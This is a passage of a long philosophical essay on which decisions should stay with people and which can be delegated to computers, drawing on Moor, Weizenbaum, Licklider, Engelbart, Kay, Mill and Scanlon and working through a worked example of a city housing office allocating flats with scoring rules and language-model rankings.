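# Which decisions computers should not make

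## What it means for a computer to decide, and what the principle claims

Since the 1970s, writers on the ethics of computing have argued about which decisions people should keep for themselves. Computers now choose driving routes, recommend drugs to physicians and help employers pick whom to hire, all of which people once did unaided. Some writers respond that, as a general principle, computers should give people more decisions to make and more free time, and should not decide for them. Nobody can test this principle as stated, because it depends on what counts as a computer deciding and combines several claims.

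The worry behind the principle predates the dispute. By 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, an early advocate of partnership between people and computers, had noticed that machines meant to extend human workers were replacing them. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) quotes his remark that "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 1976 book, summarised in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, that people should never let computers make important decisions. The philosopher James Moor replied in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that people should judge computer decision makers case by case, on evidence, and forbid them only the choice of basic goals and values. More recently and more bluntly, Neon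 Vagabond's *Why is machine decision-making bad?*, an essay on a personal website whose author signs as Novatorine, argues that machines should at most help people gather and understand information, so as to "further human decision-making power".

### Two senses of "making a decision"

Moor begins by distinguishing two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, regardless of what came before, as when someone picks any card at a magician's request. In the broad sense, it also includes the investigation and weighing that lead to the selection, as when a checkers player compares the merits of several moves before choosing one.

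With this distinction Moor can state a common objection precisely. A sceptic may grant that computers make decisions in the narrow sense, since a person can settle a question with a computer much as with a coin, and still deny that a computer can investigate or evaluate anything. Moor's counterexample is a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning. Nobody at the time had a procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw. Samuel reckoned that a complete search of the game would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which at three choices per nanosecond would take 10²¹ centuries. The program therefore had to estimate the worth of positions that it could not play out to the end. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, in its simplest form a weighted sum:

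score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures a feature of the arrangement of pieces on the board, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. Over many games, some against itself, the program adjusted the weights and tried other features from a stockpile. It played poorly at first but improved until it beat a human champion. Moor adds that only a long record against varied opponents would establish its competence.

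Moor considers the checkers program a paradigm of decision making. It finds the available moves, evaluates them and selects one based on that evaluation. People do not usually choose checkers moves by calculating a polynomial, but a patient person could, only more slowly. Moor sees no reason to deny that such a person would still be making decisions.

Samuel's checkers program does show that a computer can evaluate options, which a coin cannot, if evaluation is a job that anything might perform. Checkers suits this view of evaluation because winning provides a standard for improving the program's weights. But if weighing a prison sentence involves caring what happens to the prisoner, Samuel's program does not do that kind of weighing.

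Berkman Klein Center's *I Took a 'Decision Holiday' and Put A.I. in Charge of My Life* (2024) reports that Judith Donath has applied the coin comparison to generative AI since Moor's reply, when the journalist Kashmir Hill put such systems in charge of her daily life. Donath is also concerned that people who see these systems as too human may lose sight of the corporations behind them. Moor's argument does not address that concern, because a program may really weigh options even when a company has decided what it weighs.

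Other critics would say that even Samuel's program does not decide, because deciding has to be conscious. Moor answers that much human deciding is not conscious. People choose food and clothes with little idea why, market researchers find influences that buyers don't notice, and a driver in heavy traffic can make a series of complicated choices while thinking about something else. These cases show that a person can decide without attending to the decision, but they do not quite show that something that never attends to anything can decide, so an objector could still deny that. The denial would make little practical difference, because a selection has the same effects whether or not anyone was conscious of making it.

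Another objection is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do so. Moor thinks this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Ability is competence, while power requires being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. The public uses the president to make decisions, yet the president is still a decision maker. People can give power to a computer in the same way, and Moor thinks it is important to recognise this because whoever delegates decisions also delegates control. Delegation here means giving a computer the power to make a selection that takes effect.

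The same distinction exposes false claims of delegation. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, when the computer has only worked out which fifth of the workforce has the least seniority. In that case, managers chose the size of the cut and the seniority rule, and the computer applied the rule. The philosopher John Ladd is even warier of such claims and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, calls it an illusion that people have handed their decision-making powers to computers and made computers responsible for the outcomes. He and Moor disagree less than this suggests, because Ladd accepts that people may sometimes give computers control, and Moor holds that a computer can cause an outcome through its decision without being morally or legally responsible for it.

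### From support to delegation

People can give a computer power over a decision in steps. When a hospital physician prescribes a drug, the computer may only inform, displaying laboratory results that the physician interprets before deciding what to prescribe. At the next step, the computer recommends. With MYCIN, a 1970s program that Moor describes, the physician entered laboratory results, allergies, kidney and liver function and the site of the infection. The program recommended a treatment and could display the rules behind its conclusion, but the physician still wrote the prescription. At the third step, the computer acts unless vetoed. A hospital could install a system that sends its own prescription to the pharmacy unless a physician cancels it within the hour. At the last step, the computer acts alone, and the hospital could let it prescribe with no physician involved. Thomas Sheridan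 and William Verplank set out a fuller scale of this kind in 1978.

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on, use a coarser division. An open-loop system recommends a course of action, which a human user may or may not follow. A closed-loop system makes decisions and acts on them without human oversight. A system that acts unless a person vetoes it falls between the two. In decision support, the computer supplies information or advice and a person makes the selection. But if a physician forgets to cancel the computer's prescription, the patient receives the drug even though the physician selected nothing. On the definitions used here, such a system therefore has delegated power, though the physician can still stop it.

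The philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguishes retaining the power to override a computer in each case from retaining it through periodic reviews. For example, a hospital could let a system prescribe for every patient on its own while a committee reviews the system's record each quarter and decides whether to keep using it. Nobody would be able to overrule a bad prescription for an individual patient, but people would still have some oversight of the system.

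In the narrow sense, a decision is the selection of an option. The broad sense also includes investigating and weighing, so a computer can take over part of a decision before anyone selects an option. A computer that chooses which results to show a physician, or condenses them into one number, has already done some of the investigating and weighing. Under a rule in Novatorine's essay, information systems should not output a single score or rating, because an institution can then write a rulebook for acting on the score, and the person who is supposed to decide ends up applying the rulebook. The rule implies that a system that only informs can still take over much of a decision, depending on what it leaves for a person to weigh.

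The steps also leave out the scope of the computer's decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, notes that most people let a map application choose the route to a new place, and asks whether they are ready for a car that chooses the destination. Such a car could be at the same step as one that chooses only the route, with both acting alone.

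### The three claims in the principle

With these terms in hand, the principle separates into three claims:

- The goal claim: computing should aim to enlarge what people decide and the free time they have.
- The sorting claim: tasks divide into those that only have to get done and those that need human judgement.
- The limiting claim: computers should not make the decisions that need human judgement, even where they could.

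Novatorine has material for both halves of the goal claim, though it concerns particular uses of machines rather than computer science in general. The essay on machine decisions covers decision-making power. The material on free time is in Neon Vagabond's *Category*, a long page of notes on the same site. *Category* lists letting people "work less, and endure less tedium" among the good ends of language models, and insurance and hiring decisions among the bad uses.

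The sorting claim comes from more academic work. Fischer (2022) calls for understanding which tasks to reserve for educated human minds, and contrasts technologies that empower people with technologies that replace them. From here on, a completion task is one where all that matters is that it gets done, no matter who or what does it. A judgement task is one where a person's own weighing of reasons is part of what makes the result acceptable or valuable. Moor similarly distinguishes decisions that can be marked correct or incorrect from those that often cannot, but this distinction concerns how to check a decision and does not by itself reserve any decision for people.

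A person can hold some of these claims and reject others. Licklider's hopes for partnership did not commit him to a permanent limit. Macroresilience credits him with predicting a long interim before full automation, when people and computers would have to work closely together. Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI* comes close to the goal claim in calling for "greater human control of ever-increasing automation". It also rejects control by autonomous algorithms that people cannot see or influence, but that objection would apply to a completion task as much as to a judgement task.

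Limits can also be justified on grounds unrelated to the goal. Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, argues that the law should require humans to actively constrain and oversee machine judgements, because these may cause harm and because bad decisions will soon be impossible to repair afterwards as the algorithms spread and grow more complex. Ladd holds that people must keep the ability to take back control wherever a computer error could be disastrous, whether or not the task calls for judgement. Both arguments would hold even if the restrictions reduced people's leisure and gave them nothing interesting to decide.

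One can also divide tasks between people and computers without setting a fixed limit on what computers should do. Ladd thinks computers are better suited to fast, accurate processing over long unbroken periods, and people to situations prone to surprises and accidents, where judgement is needed. This divides tasks by who does them better, so if computers came to handle surprises better than people do, the same reasoning would give those tasks to computers.

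Deriving the limit from the goal therefore requires an extra premise, that each judgement task handed to a computer leaves people with less to decide overall. Handing over a task often has this effect, but not always. Managing savings takes a lot of judgement, yet a person who lets a computer do it may use the hours she gains for choices she cares about more, and she is then better off by the standard of the goal claim.

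### "Cannot" and "ought not"

The words "even where they could" separate the limiting claim from doubts about what computers can do. Logicians have proved some limits on what computers can do. One example is the halting problem: no computer can have a general method for determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Moor points out that computers would probably be better than people at predicting in practice whether complicated programs will stop, and that the limit seems to apply to people too. If it does, it gives no reason to keep a decision human.

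Most claims about what computers can do are empirical, and confident ones have often been wrong. A principle based on what computers cannot do has to be revised whenever they become able to do it. In 1958 the artificial intelligence researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell announced that machines would, in the visible future, handle the full range of problems that human minds handle. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus judged further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor thought that neither side had the evidence. His example was DENDRAL, a program that matched the best human experts at working out the structure of certain families of molecules, when computers were at novice level or worse in most of the rest of chemistry. Novatorine's notes contain a similarly confident claim, that language models will never reason reliably. One of the reasons given, that such models cannot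 look things up, no longer holds for models with access to a search engine.

In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even arrive at correct ones. But he argues that they "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their answers on bases that no human being should accept. His terms differ from Moor's. According to Just Tech, Weizenbaum uses "deciding" for computation, which people can ultimately program, and "choosing" for the product of judgement, which includes emotion and can compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers.

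Weizenbaum's view that computers ought not to make certain decisions still rests on a claim about what they cannot do, since he believes they will always lack compassion and wisdom. He objects to how they reach an answer, so a long run of correct verdicts would not refute him as it would refute someone who objected only to errors. Moor therefore challenges the claim that the bases of a computer's decisions must "always and necessarily" be unacceptable. If Weizenbaum means the computer's inner workings, an outsider to human life can still be competent given enough information, just as a machine that never catches an infection may be good at treating one. If he means the reasons a computer could offer, these could conceivably be excellent and even include a fine theory of justice. This is enough to answer the claim, but it does not settle whether a defendant is owed a judge who understands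 what a sentence is like to serve, because a computer could state excellent reasons for a sentence without that understanding.

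## Tasks where only completion matters and tasks that need judgement

The sorting claim is plausible at the extremes. Washing shirts seems only to need finishing, and sentencing a defendant seems to need judgement, but anyone applying the claim also has to place the many tasks in between. There are at least four possible tests, based on different criteria: whether anyone would mind, what a person is engaged in, how people can check the result, and whether a calculation could settle the matter.

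### Whether anyone minds, and what a person is engaged in

The simplest test is whether anyone minds who or what does the task, as long as it gets done. Sorting cheques is a good example. Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum's early programs, reports that yearly cheque use in the United States doubled from four billion to eight billion between 1943 and 1952. Weizenbaum worked on the system that let the Bank of America process cheques automatically by reading magnetic characters along the bottom edge. People who write cheques do not care whether a clerk or a machine sorts them. A clerk who loses her job will care, but if she minds only the lost wage, she would mind just as much if people stopped writing cheques. The test must therefore count only objections that are not about pay.

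People often mind computers taking over even small things. Firestone (2023), in *Considered Harmful*, asks why anyone would automate looking after a cat, a flat or a family, since people do these things for enjoyment rather than to be effective. Moor imagines a computer that competently decides which shoe a person should put on first each morning. He thinks the intrusion would make life worse, even though the choice hardly matters.

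Asking who would mind shows what people care about, but not how much weight it should have, and Moor gives reasons not to treat this test as final. If a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives than physicians' did, that could outweigh people's wish to make those decisions themselves. Some factory work is also so boring or dangerous that it might be better to give it to a computer even if the computer did it somewhat worse.

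Alan Kay, a computer scientist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, made a different distinction. His group was designing a personal computer for people with no technical training, and over four years it invited about 250 children and 50 adults to try the software. In *Microelectronics and the Personal Computer*, Kay (1977) credits the children with helping to find an ethic: "Do not automate the work you are engaged in, only the materials." By this rule, someone who likes to draw should program new paints but keep doing the drawing, and someone who likes to play music should make a new kind of instrument, not a player piano.

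With software from Kay's laboratory, a musician played on a keyboard while the computer wrote down the notes as a score, which she could then edit and play back. For a professional music copyist, however, writing out the notes is the work. Kay's distinction therefore depends on who is doing the task as well as on the task itself. He reports without complaint that managers who tried the computer wanted to automate their paperwork and accounts.

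A task can also change from one kind to the other while someone is working on it. One professional artist spent several months programming tools that resembled the ones he used on paper. He eventually found he could program textures that ink and paint could not produce. Programming, which had started as a way to prepare his materials, became part of his art.

Kay's advice is for people deciding how to do their own work, so it offers little guidance on decisions about other people. He does find it "profoundly disturbing" that organisations take decisions from computer models. But his stated reason is the state of computing at the time, so his objection would weaken as the models improved.

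### Whether people can check the result or calculate it

Moor distinguishes between clear and fuzzy standards for judging how good a decision maker is. Under clear standards, people can mark every decision, or every series of decisions, correct or incorrect. For example, someone who bets on horses soon has a record, because each horse either wins or does not. If the record shows that he routinely wins or keeps losing, it hardly matters whether he can explain his picks. Explanations become important only when the record is missing or people do not trust it.

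When standards are fuzzy, at least some decisions are hard to mark as right or wrong. Moor's examples include choosing a career and grading essays. It may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but one can examine her reasons for each grade. The fuzzier the standards, the more people have to rely on such reasons to judge a decision maker's competence. Many tasks fall between the extremes of clear and fuzzy standards, and some are easier to judge as a whole than in their parts. A single move in checkers can be hard to judge, even though it is clear whether the game was won.

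Moor does not reserve tasks with fuzzy standards for people, and MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections, helps to explain why. Experts disagreed about the right therapy in some cases, so MYCIN could not have an entirely clear record. But in a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable 75 percent of the time, and a physician could ask for its reasons. Fuzzy standards increase the need for reasons, but they don't show that the reasons must come from a person. MYCIN's reasons were good evidence because it displayed the same rules it used to reach its conclusions. A plausible rationale unconnected to a program's selection would give a physician much weaker evidence.

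Weizenbaum's test is whether a task calls for deciding, which people can program, or choosing, which takes judgement. Berry quotes his remark that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". Weizenbaum also quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's complaint about policy makers who "did not judge; they calculated".

Choosing a career is a task that needs judgement. In *The Future Does Not Compute*, Talbott (1995) describes a sober method of listing your skills, tastes and finances, comparing them with what each vocation requires, and taking the closest match. He doubts that anyone has ever made an important decision by adding up the factors "and then obeying the sum". A person choosing a career is deciding what to become, and the list describes only what she is already like.

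A lecture slide from the University of Southampton responds to the claim that computers cannot choose by noting that it is not clear whether people can either. This is a problem for Weizenbaum's test if choosing requires some special human freedom. But we can ask more narrowly whether a correct calculation would settle the matter. In Samuel's checkers program, a weighted sum can settle the move because wins and losses show which weights are good. A person choosing a career could also use a weighted sum, but she has no comparable way to find out how much a higher salary should count against free evenings. She has to set those weights herself, and in doing so she makes the choice. She may learn something from later contentment or regret, but by then the career may have changed what she cares about.

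### The same cases under all four tests

The table applies the tests to seven cases. In it, both clear standards and deciding count as reasons to let a computer do the task, although Moor would not use his distinction that way.

| Case | Would anyone mind? | Work or materials? | Clear or fuzzy standards? | Deciding or choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Rarely | Materials, for most people | Clear | Deciding |
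| Tax arithmetic | No | Materials | Clear | Deciding |
| Reading a scan | Most patients mind about accuracy more than about who reads it | A radiologist's work, a surgeon's materials | Mostly clear, once later tests show what was there | Mostly deciding |
| Chess for pleasure | Yes, the players | Work | Clear | Deciding |
| Grading an essay | Some teachers and students | Work for some teachers, a chore for others | Fuzzy | Choosing |
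| Sentencing | Yes, many defendants and much of the public | The judge's work | Fuzzy | Choosing |
| A eulogy | Yes, the mourners | Work | Fuzzy | Choosing |

The tests agree about laundry, tax arithmetic, sentencing and eulogies, but they split evenly over chess. Chess looks like a job for a computer on the last two tests, clear standards and computability, because everyone can see who won and a computer can calculate strong moves. But two friends who let computers play their game for them would have nothing left to do. Passing these two tests means that a computer could do the task, which gives the friends no reason to stop playing.

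The scan shows a gap in Kay's advice. It is work for the radiologist and materials for the surgeon, but neither description takes into account what the patient wants. Essays have fuzzy standards, and the teacher has to weigh originality against accuracy when marking them. Yet a tired teacher with ninety essays to mark and a student who only wants the grade may both be glad to let a computer do it. Choosing background music for a car park is a more extreme case, because no selection is correct or incorrect and hardly anyone minds who makes it.

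### Two things that "judgement" can mean

Chess and sentencing are both worth keeping for people, but for different reasons. Chess is worth playing oneself. A player is free to let a computer choose her moves if her opponent agrees, though she gives up some of her own enjoyment. A judge cannot hand over sentencing just because he finds it tedious if he owes the defendant his judgement. The players are entitled to give up the human part of chess, but in sentencing that choice would belong to the defendant, if anyone, although Weizenbaum's critics would deny that defendants have a claim to human judgement.

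There can be two reasons for a person, rather than a computer, to write a eulogy. A daughter may value writing one for her father because finding the words is part of grieving, and the other mourners may expect to hear from someone who knew him. If she would rather not write it, the first reason no longer applies, but the second still does, and her brother might write it instead.

Chess and sentencing are both judgement tasks, but they differ in whether there is a reason to forbid computers to do them. If a task is valuable to do oneself, as chess is, people should be able to keep doing it, but this is no reason to forbid a computer to do it for someone else. Chess players can ignore chess programs. If people owe others their judgement, as a judge may owe a defendant, there may be a reason to forbid delegation, at least without the consent of those others.

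Some tasks also fall outside both of the sorting claim's categories. Looking after his cat is not a completion task for Firestone, because he does not do it merely so that it gets done. But filling a food bowl involves almost no weighing of reasons, so it is hard to call it a judgement task. People can value doing something that requires no judgement. The sorting claim could allow for such tasks, but then the need for judgement would no longer be the only reason to keep a task human.

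### A housing office with 100 flats

Suppose a city housing office has 100 flats for 1,000 applicants. The staff check forms, add up incomes, rank applicants by points, grant exceptions and define what counts as need.

A computer can check whether an applicant has filled in every field and whether the dates are possible. These checks have a clear standard, and few people would want to do them by hand. But an applicant who is asked whether an abusive relationship made her homeless may leave the answer blank because the question does not apply, or because her partner is in the room. The computer can flag the blank, but deciding what to do about it takes judgement. If the office programs the computer to reject incomplete forms, the office has decided how to treat her without considering her case.

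Adding up income is arithmetic once the office has settled what counts as income. Deciding whether to count an irregular loan from an applicant's brother takes judgement, though a single rule can cover all 1,000 applicants.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) describes a family of questionnaires that more than a thousand North American communities have used to rank homeless households. Applicants answer questions about their housing history, health and social support, and a fixed rubric turns the answers into a score. Suppose the housing office awards 2 points for each year without a home and 9 for a severe illness. Someone with five years and no illness gets 10 points, and someone with one year and a severe illness gets 11 and ranks higher. Once the office has set the points, ranking is a completion task, because anyone who adds correctly will get the same result. But if the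 office raises the award to 3 points a year, the scores become 15 and 12, and the order reverses. A computer can apply either rule, but no one can decide which rule is better by arithmetic alone.

The computer may also need instructions about ties. If the applicants in places 96 to 110 all have the same score, the office has five flats left for fifteen people. A computer can run a lottery among them, but someone has to decide that a lottery is fair.

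An office could instead drop the points and ask a language model to rank the applicants. Pokharel and colleagues tried this with records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who were homeless in St. Louis. They had each of two models pick one household from each of many pairs, then combined the answers into a ranking. They repeated the procedure and compared the two rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations between repeated rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, and the correlations between the models' rankings and the official scores ranged from about −0.20 to 0.22.

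The official scores are a questionable standard, since critics say these questionnaires are biased and oversimplify. It is more worrying that two runs of the same model disagreed, because an applicant's place could depend on which run the office happened to use. However, to keep the records confidential, Pokharel and colleagues used small models from 2024 that could run on their own computers. In a separate test with larger models, the answers about any one pair of households were fairly consistent across runs.

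When a computer ranks households using a points system, people have already defined need, so only completion matters. A language model that ranks households without set points also decides, in effect, what counts as need. That task requires judgement, even if the model is made more consistent.

Of all the office's work, handling exceptions seems to need human judgement most. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied how caseworkers in St. Louis placed homeless households between 2007 and 2014, before the city had an explicit formula. They looked for rules of at most four steps that would predict the placements. They scored each rule by the chance that it would rank a household that received a service above one that did not, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The rules reached 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing, a scarcer and more intensive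 programme.

Pokharel and colleagues treated the placements that these rules failed to predict as discretion. When caseworkers used discretion to move households from shelter to transitional housing, those households stood to gain more than households picked at random. Households moved the other way showed no such pattern. The gains are estimates from a statistical model, not observed outcomes. The caseworkers never saw these estimates, so they seem to have noticed something that the short rules did not include.

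However, more complex models predicted the placements much better, with scores of 0.95 for shelter and 0.94 for transitional housing. Much of what looked like discretion therefore followed patterns that a computer could learn. If an office wants exceptions only because they improve outcomes, a computer might be able to grant them too. The office would then need another reason to have a person decide, perhaps that an applicant whom the rules treat badly should be able to explain her situation to someone.

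Part of the decision about when to make an exception is also calculable. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, point out that exceptions are scarce, because housing is limited and managers keep watch, so making one today leaves fewer for later. In their model, the default policy favours the most vulnerable household, and an exception favours another household that would benefit more. Call the extra benefit Δ. With τ periods left, including the current one, and k exceptions left, the office should make an exception if

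Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here V is the total welfare that the office can expect from the remaining periods, so the right-hand side is the value of saving the exception. Suppose the office has two weeks and one exception left. Each week, using an exception has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, a 25% chance of bringing a gain of 4 and a 25% chance of bringing a gain of 36. An exception saved for the final week is therefore worth 10 on average. The office should use its exception this week for a gain of 36, but not for a gain of 4.

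If every gain doubled, the threshold would double too, and the office would make exceptions just as often. When it should make them depends on how the gains are distributed. If a few cases bring enormous gains, the office should save its exceptions for those cases, and if the gains are all similar, it should use its exceptions earlier. A computer can work all this out, but someone first has to estimate how much a flat would benefit a particular household, and to accept that the office should maximise total benefit.

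People sometimes make exceptions for reasons an applicant would not accept. In the St. Louis records, exceptions peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules may explain this, but an applicant refused on a Thursday could reasonably complain.

Need still has to be defined. Suppose a man sleeping outdoors has a 10 percent chance of being in stable housing in two years if he isn't given a flat, and a 30 percent chance if he is. For a woman in a shelter, the chances are 30 and 80 percent. He is worse off, but a flat would raise her chance by 50 percentage points and his by 20. American homelessness services now put the most vulnerable first, whereas medical triage often prioritises patients by expected improvement.

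*Street-Level AI* also describes an earlier experiment in which 458 online participants chose which of two homeless households should get more intensive help. They divided along the same lines, some favouring households at greater risk and others those with better prospects. Knowing how the man and the woman fared would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides would count different results as success. People would mind a computer making this decision, the standards are fuzzy, and calculation cannot determine how much weight each consideration should get. The people responsible for the office should make the decision, if they can keep such questions of value apart from questions of fact.

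With the work divided like this, the computer handles 1,000 forms, 1,000 incomes and 1,000 scores. People define need once, interpret occasional blank answers and consider the applicants for whom the formula works badly. This takes them far less time than the computer saves, but their definition of need affects who gets almost every flat.

### Three difficulties for the sorting claim

Most jobs, like those in the housing office, mix both kinds of task, so it is best to sort the parts of each job separately. This works well when a part produces a small, definite result, such as a total, but less well when people notice things in passing. A clerk adding up income may see that an applicant's pay stopped in the month her child went into hospital, and mention it to a caseworker. A computer that only adds will pass on only the correct total. The office can have it flag sudden drops in income, but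 such flags will catch only what somebody thought of in advance. Some jobs have hardly any parts to separate. A computer could check the dates in a eulogy, but it could do little else without starting to write it.

Dividing a job into parts also takes judgement. Someone had to see that a blank answer about abuse differs from a blank postcode. The claim that tasks can be sorted into those that need judgement and those that only need completing can still hold for parts of a job, but people who accept it and let a computer do the sorting hand over one of the decisions they meant to keep.

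The same task can also fall into different categories for different people. One person enjoys cleaning a flat, while another only wants it to be clean. Kay calls it a crutch to have a computer remember what we could remember ourselves, but many people are happy never to memorise a phone number. For tasks that are valuable to do oneself, the best approach is to let people decide which ones to hand over. Software can offer to do the accounts, for example, but still let someone who enjoys doing them do so.

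That reply does not apply to tasks done for other people. A clerk who loves arithmetic has no right to add up 1,000 incomes by hand if that delays the flats, and a caseworker cannot stop hearing appeals just because they hate it. The applicants' claims matter more than the workers' tastes. But applicants also differ, since one may want to explain her debts to a person and another may be too embarrassed and prefer a form. An office could let applicants ask for a person without requiring everyone to see one. This resolves the difficulty, but it means that no single list of judgement tasks holds for everybody.

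The hardest problem is how people learn judgement. *Street-Level AI* attributes much of caseworkers' expertise to dealing directly with the people their decisions affect. Someone who has handled hundreds of ordinary applications can tell when one is strange. If a computer takes over the ordinary cases, a new caseworker will see only the strange ones. An office that sorts its tasks correctly today could then have nobody able to do the judgement tasks in ten years. Pokharel and colleagues did not test this, and how much skill people would lose is an empirical question.

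One reply is that people learn nothing from some routine work. A caseworker probably learns little about hardship from adding up income but may learn a lot from an interview, so the office could automate the sums and keep the interviews. A better reply is that the office can deliberately preserve caseworkers' contact with ordinary applications. It might have each new caseworker handle 50 randomly chosen applications from start to finish every year, including the parts that a computer does faster. The applicant would only need the application completed, but the caseworker would learn from doing it. This training costs money, and an office that automated its forms to save staff time would be under pressure to cut it first.

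## Why more human decisions and more leisure might be the goal

The goal claim is that computing should aim for people to make more decisions and work shorter hours. Correctly sorting a housing office's tasks would not show that its staff should do either. Psychologists and engineers made the early case for more human decisions because they wanted computers to help people think. Economists and philosophers made the case for more leisure because they hoped machines would let people work less.

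### Computers that extend people

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he counted as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech in background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their data, after which he saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often picked problems according to how much clerical work they involved.

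Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, so the figure may not hold for anyone else. But it suggests how a computer could give someone more to decide without making any decisions for her. If the computer did the searching, calculating and plotting, she could take on problems that had been too laborious before.

In the partnership he wanted, people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. The operators who stayed on to help automated systems might still make many decisions, but they no longer directed the work. Counting people's decisions would not show this difference.

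Licklider thought this partnership might last 10 years or 500 before machines outdid people at most kinds of thinking. He qualified even his claim that people would set the goals with "at least in the early years".

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned a similar hope into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), he defined the aim as increasing people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect using a computer "clerk" to design a building on a steep hillside. The architect chooses the layout, and the clerk shows it from any angle. When he checks the windows for glare, the clerk calculates that one will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings. The architect can then decide what to do about that window, a decision he might not otherwise have known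 he had to make.

*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) describes a simpler tool, an imaginary typewriter that copies passages from old drafts when the writer runs a stylus over them. Because rearranging a draft would take little effort, writers could follow more complicated trains of thought. Engelbart expected an improvement in one basic skill to change how people did everything that depended on it.

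He justified the programme by its results. He thought the complexity of society's problems was growing faster than its population and output, and that the ability to solve them was possibly society's most important resource. This is a good reason to help architects as long as architects with computers design better buildings than computers alone. Anyone who thinks architects should keep designing even if that stops being true needs another reason.

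Licklider's figures also show that more human decisions and more leisure compete for the same time. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. By his proportions, she spends 34 hours on preparation and 6 on thinking. If a computer took over all the preparation, she could make the same decisions in 6 hours and have the other 34 free. Or she could keep working 40 hours and do more than six times as much thinking. She could also divide the 34 hours between thinking and leisure. Once no preparation is left to automate, she can get more free time only by thinking faster or giving up decisions.

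### The aim of automating whatever can be automated

Many computer scientists describe their field in terms of automation. *Computing as a Discipline* (Denning, Comer and colleagues, 1989), a paper by a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives the fundamental question of computing as "What can be (efficiently) automated?" People can ask what computers can do without committing to having them do it. The task force also says that computing tends to study aids for people who work with information, which is close to what Engelbart wanted.

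*To Produce and Serve* (2023) argues that computer science has consistently put efficiency, productivity and compliance first, and that these values suit the companies and state agencies that pay for it. Engelbart's 1962 report on augmenting people is a partial counterexample, because the United States Air Force paid for it as well as for automating people's work. But Engelbart offered the Air Force more effective problem solvers, which is also a kind of productivity.

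Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, introduced a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI systems, with the goal of "the full automation of the economy". They want the systems to learn long tasks that lack clear criteria for success, not only completion tasks. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, described the hostile reaction.

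Supporters of the goal claim should take the founders' argument seriously. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to create vast abundance and much higher living standards, which could give people far more free time than any partnership with computers. But they also measure their potential market by wages, around $18 trillion a year in the United States. Workers live on those wages, so abundance would bring them leisure only if they received a share of it in some other way.

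### Why people might want to decide for themselves

John Stuart Mill gives a reason for people to keep making decisions even if doing so doesn't lead to better results. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people exercise their perception, judgement and even moral preference "only in making a choice". Someone who merely follows custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice. Mill compares these faculties to muscles, which improve only with use. He admits that a person might be kept on a good path without using them, but asks what she would then be worth as a human being.

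Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and try court cases. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them, even though he considered the people of his own day poor specimens of what human beings could become. But a woman who has a machine build her house has not been replaced by it, and she may well use her judgement on something else. Mill's argument supports giving everyone a good supply of choices that demand some thought, and fifty choices between nearly identical phone contracts would add little to that supply.

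His argument also works best for decisions people make about their own lives. A judge may grow wiser by passing sentence, but a defendant could fairly object to spending an extra year in prison so that the judge can learn.

In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures he gave at Oxford in 1986, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon gives several reasons why people want outcomes to depend on their choices. The first is that choice has instrumental value. Someone who orders his own dinner, for example, usually gets food he likes. How much choosing helps him depends on whether he knows the dishes and is sober, and on how well someone else could choose for him. In an exotic restaurant, Scanlon might eat better if his more sophisticated friends ordered. By the same reasoning, choosing has less instrumental value as computers get better at predicting what people will like.

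Choice can also have demonstrative value, because it shows something about the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to choose an anniversary present for his wife himself, although she would be more likely to like one she picked. A present he chose reflects his feelings for her and his memory of what she enjoys. He feels the same about furnishing his flat and, more strongly, about choosing a career. A computer could suggest a better present, but if he simply accepted the suggestion, the present would reflect less of what he feels and remembers.

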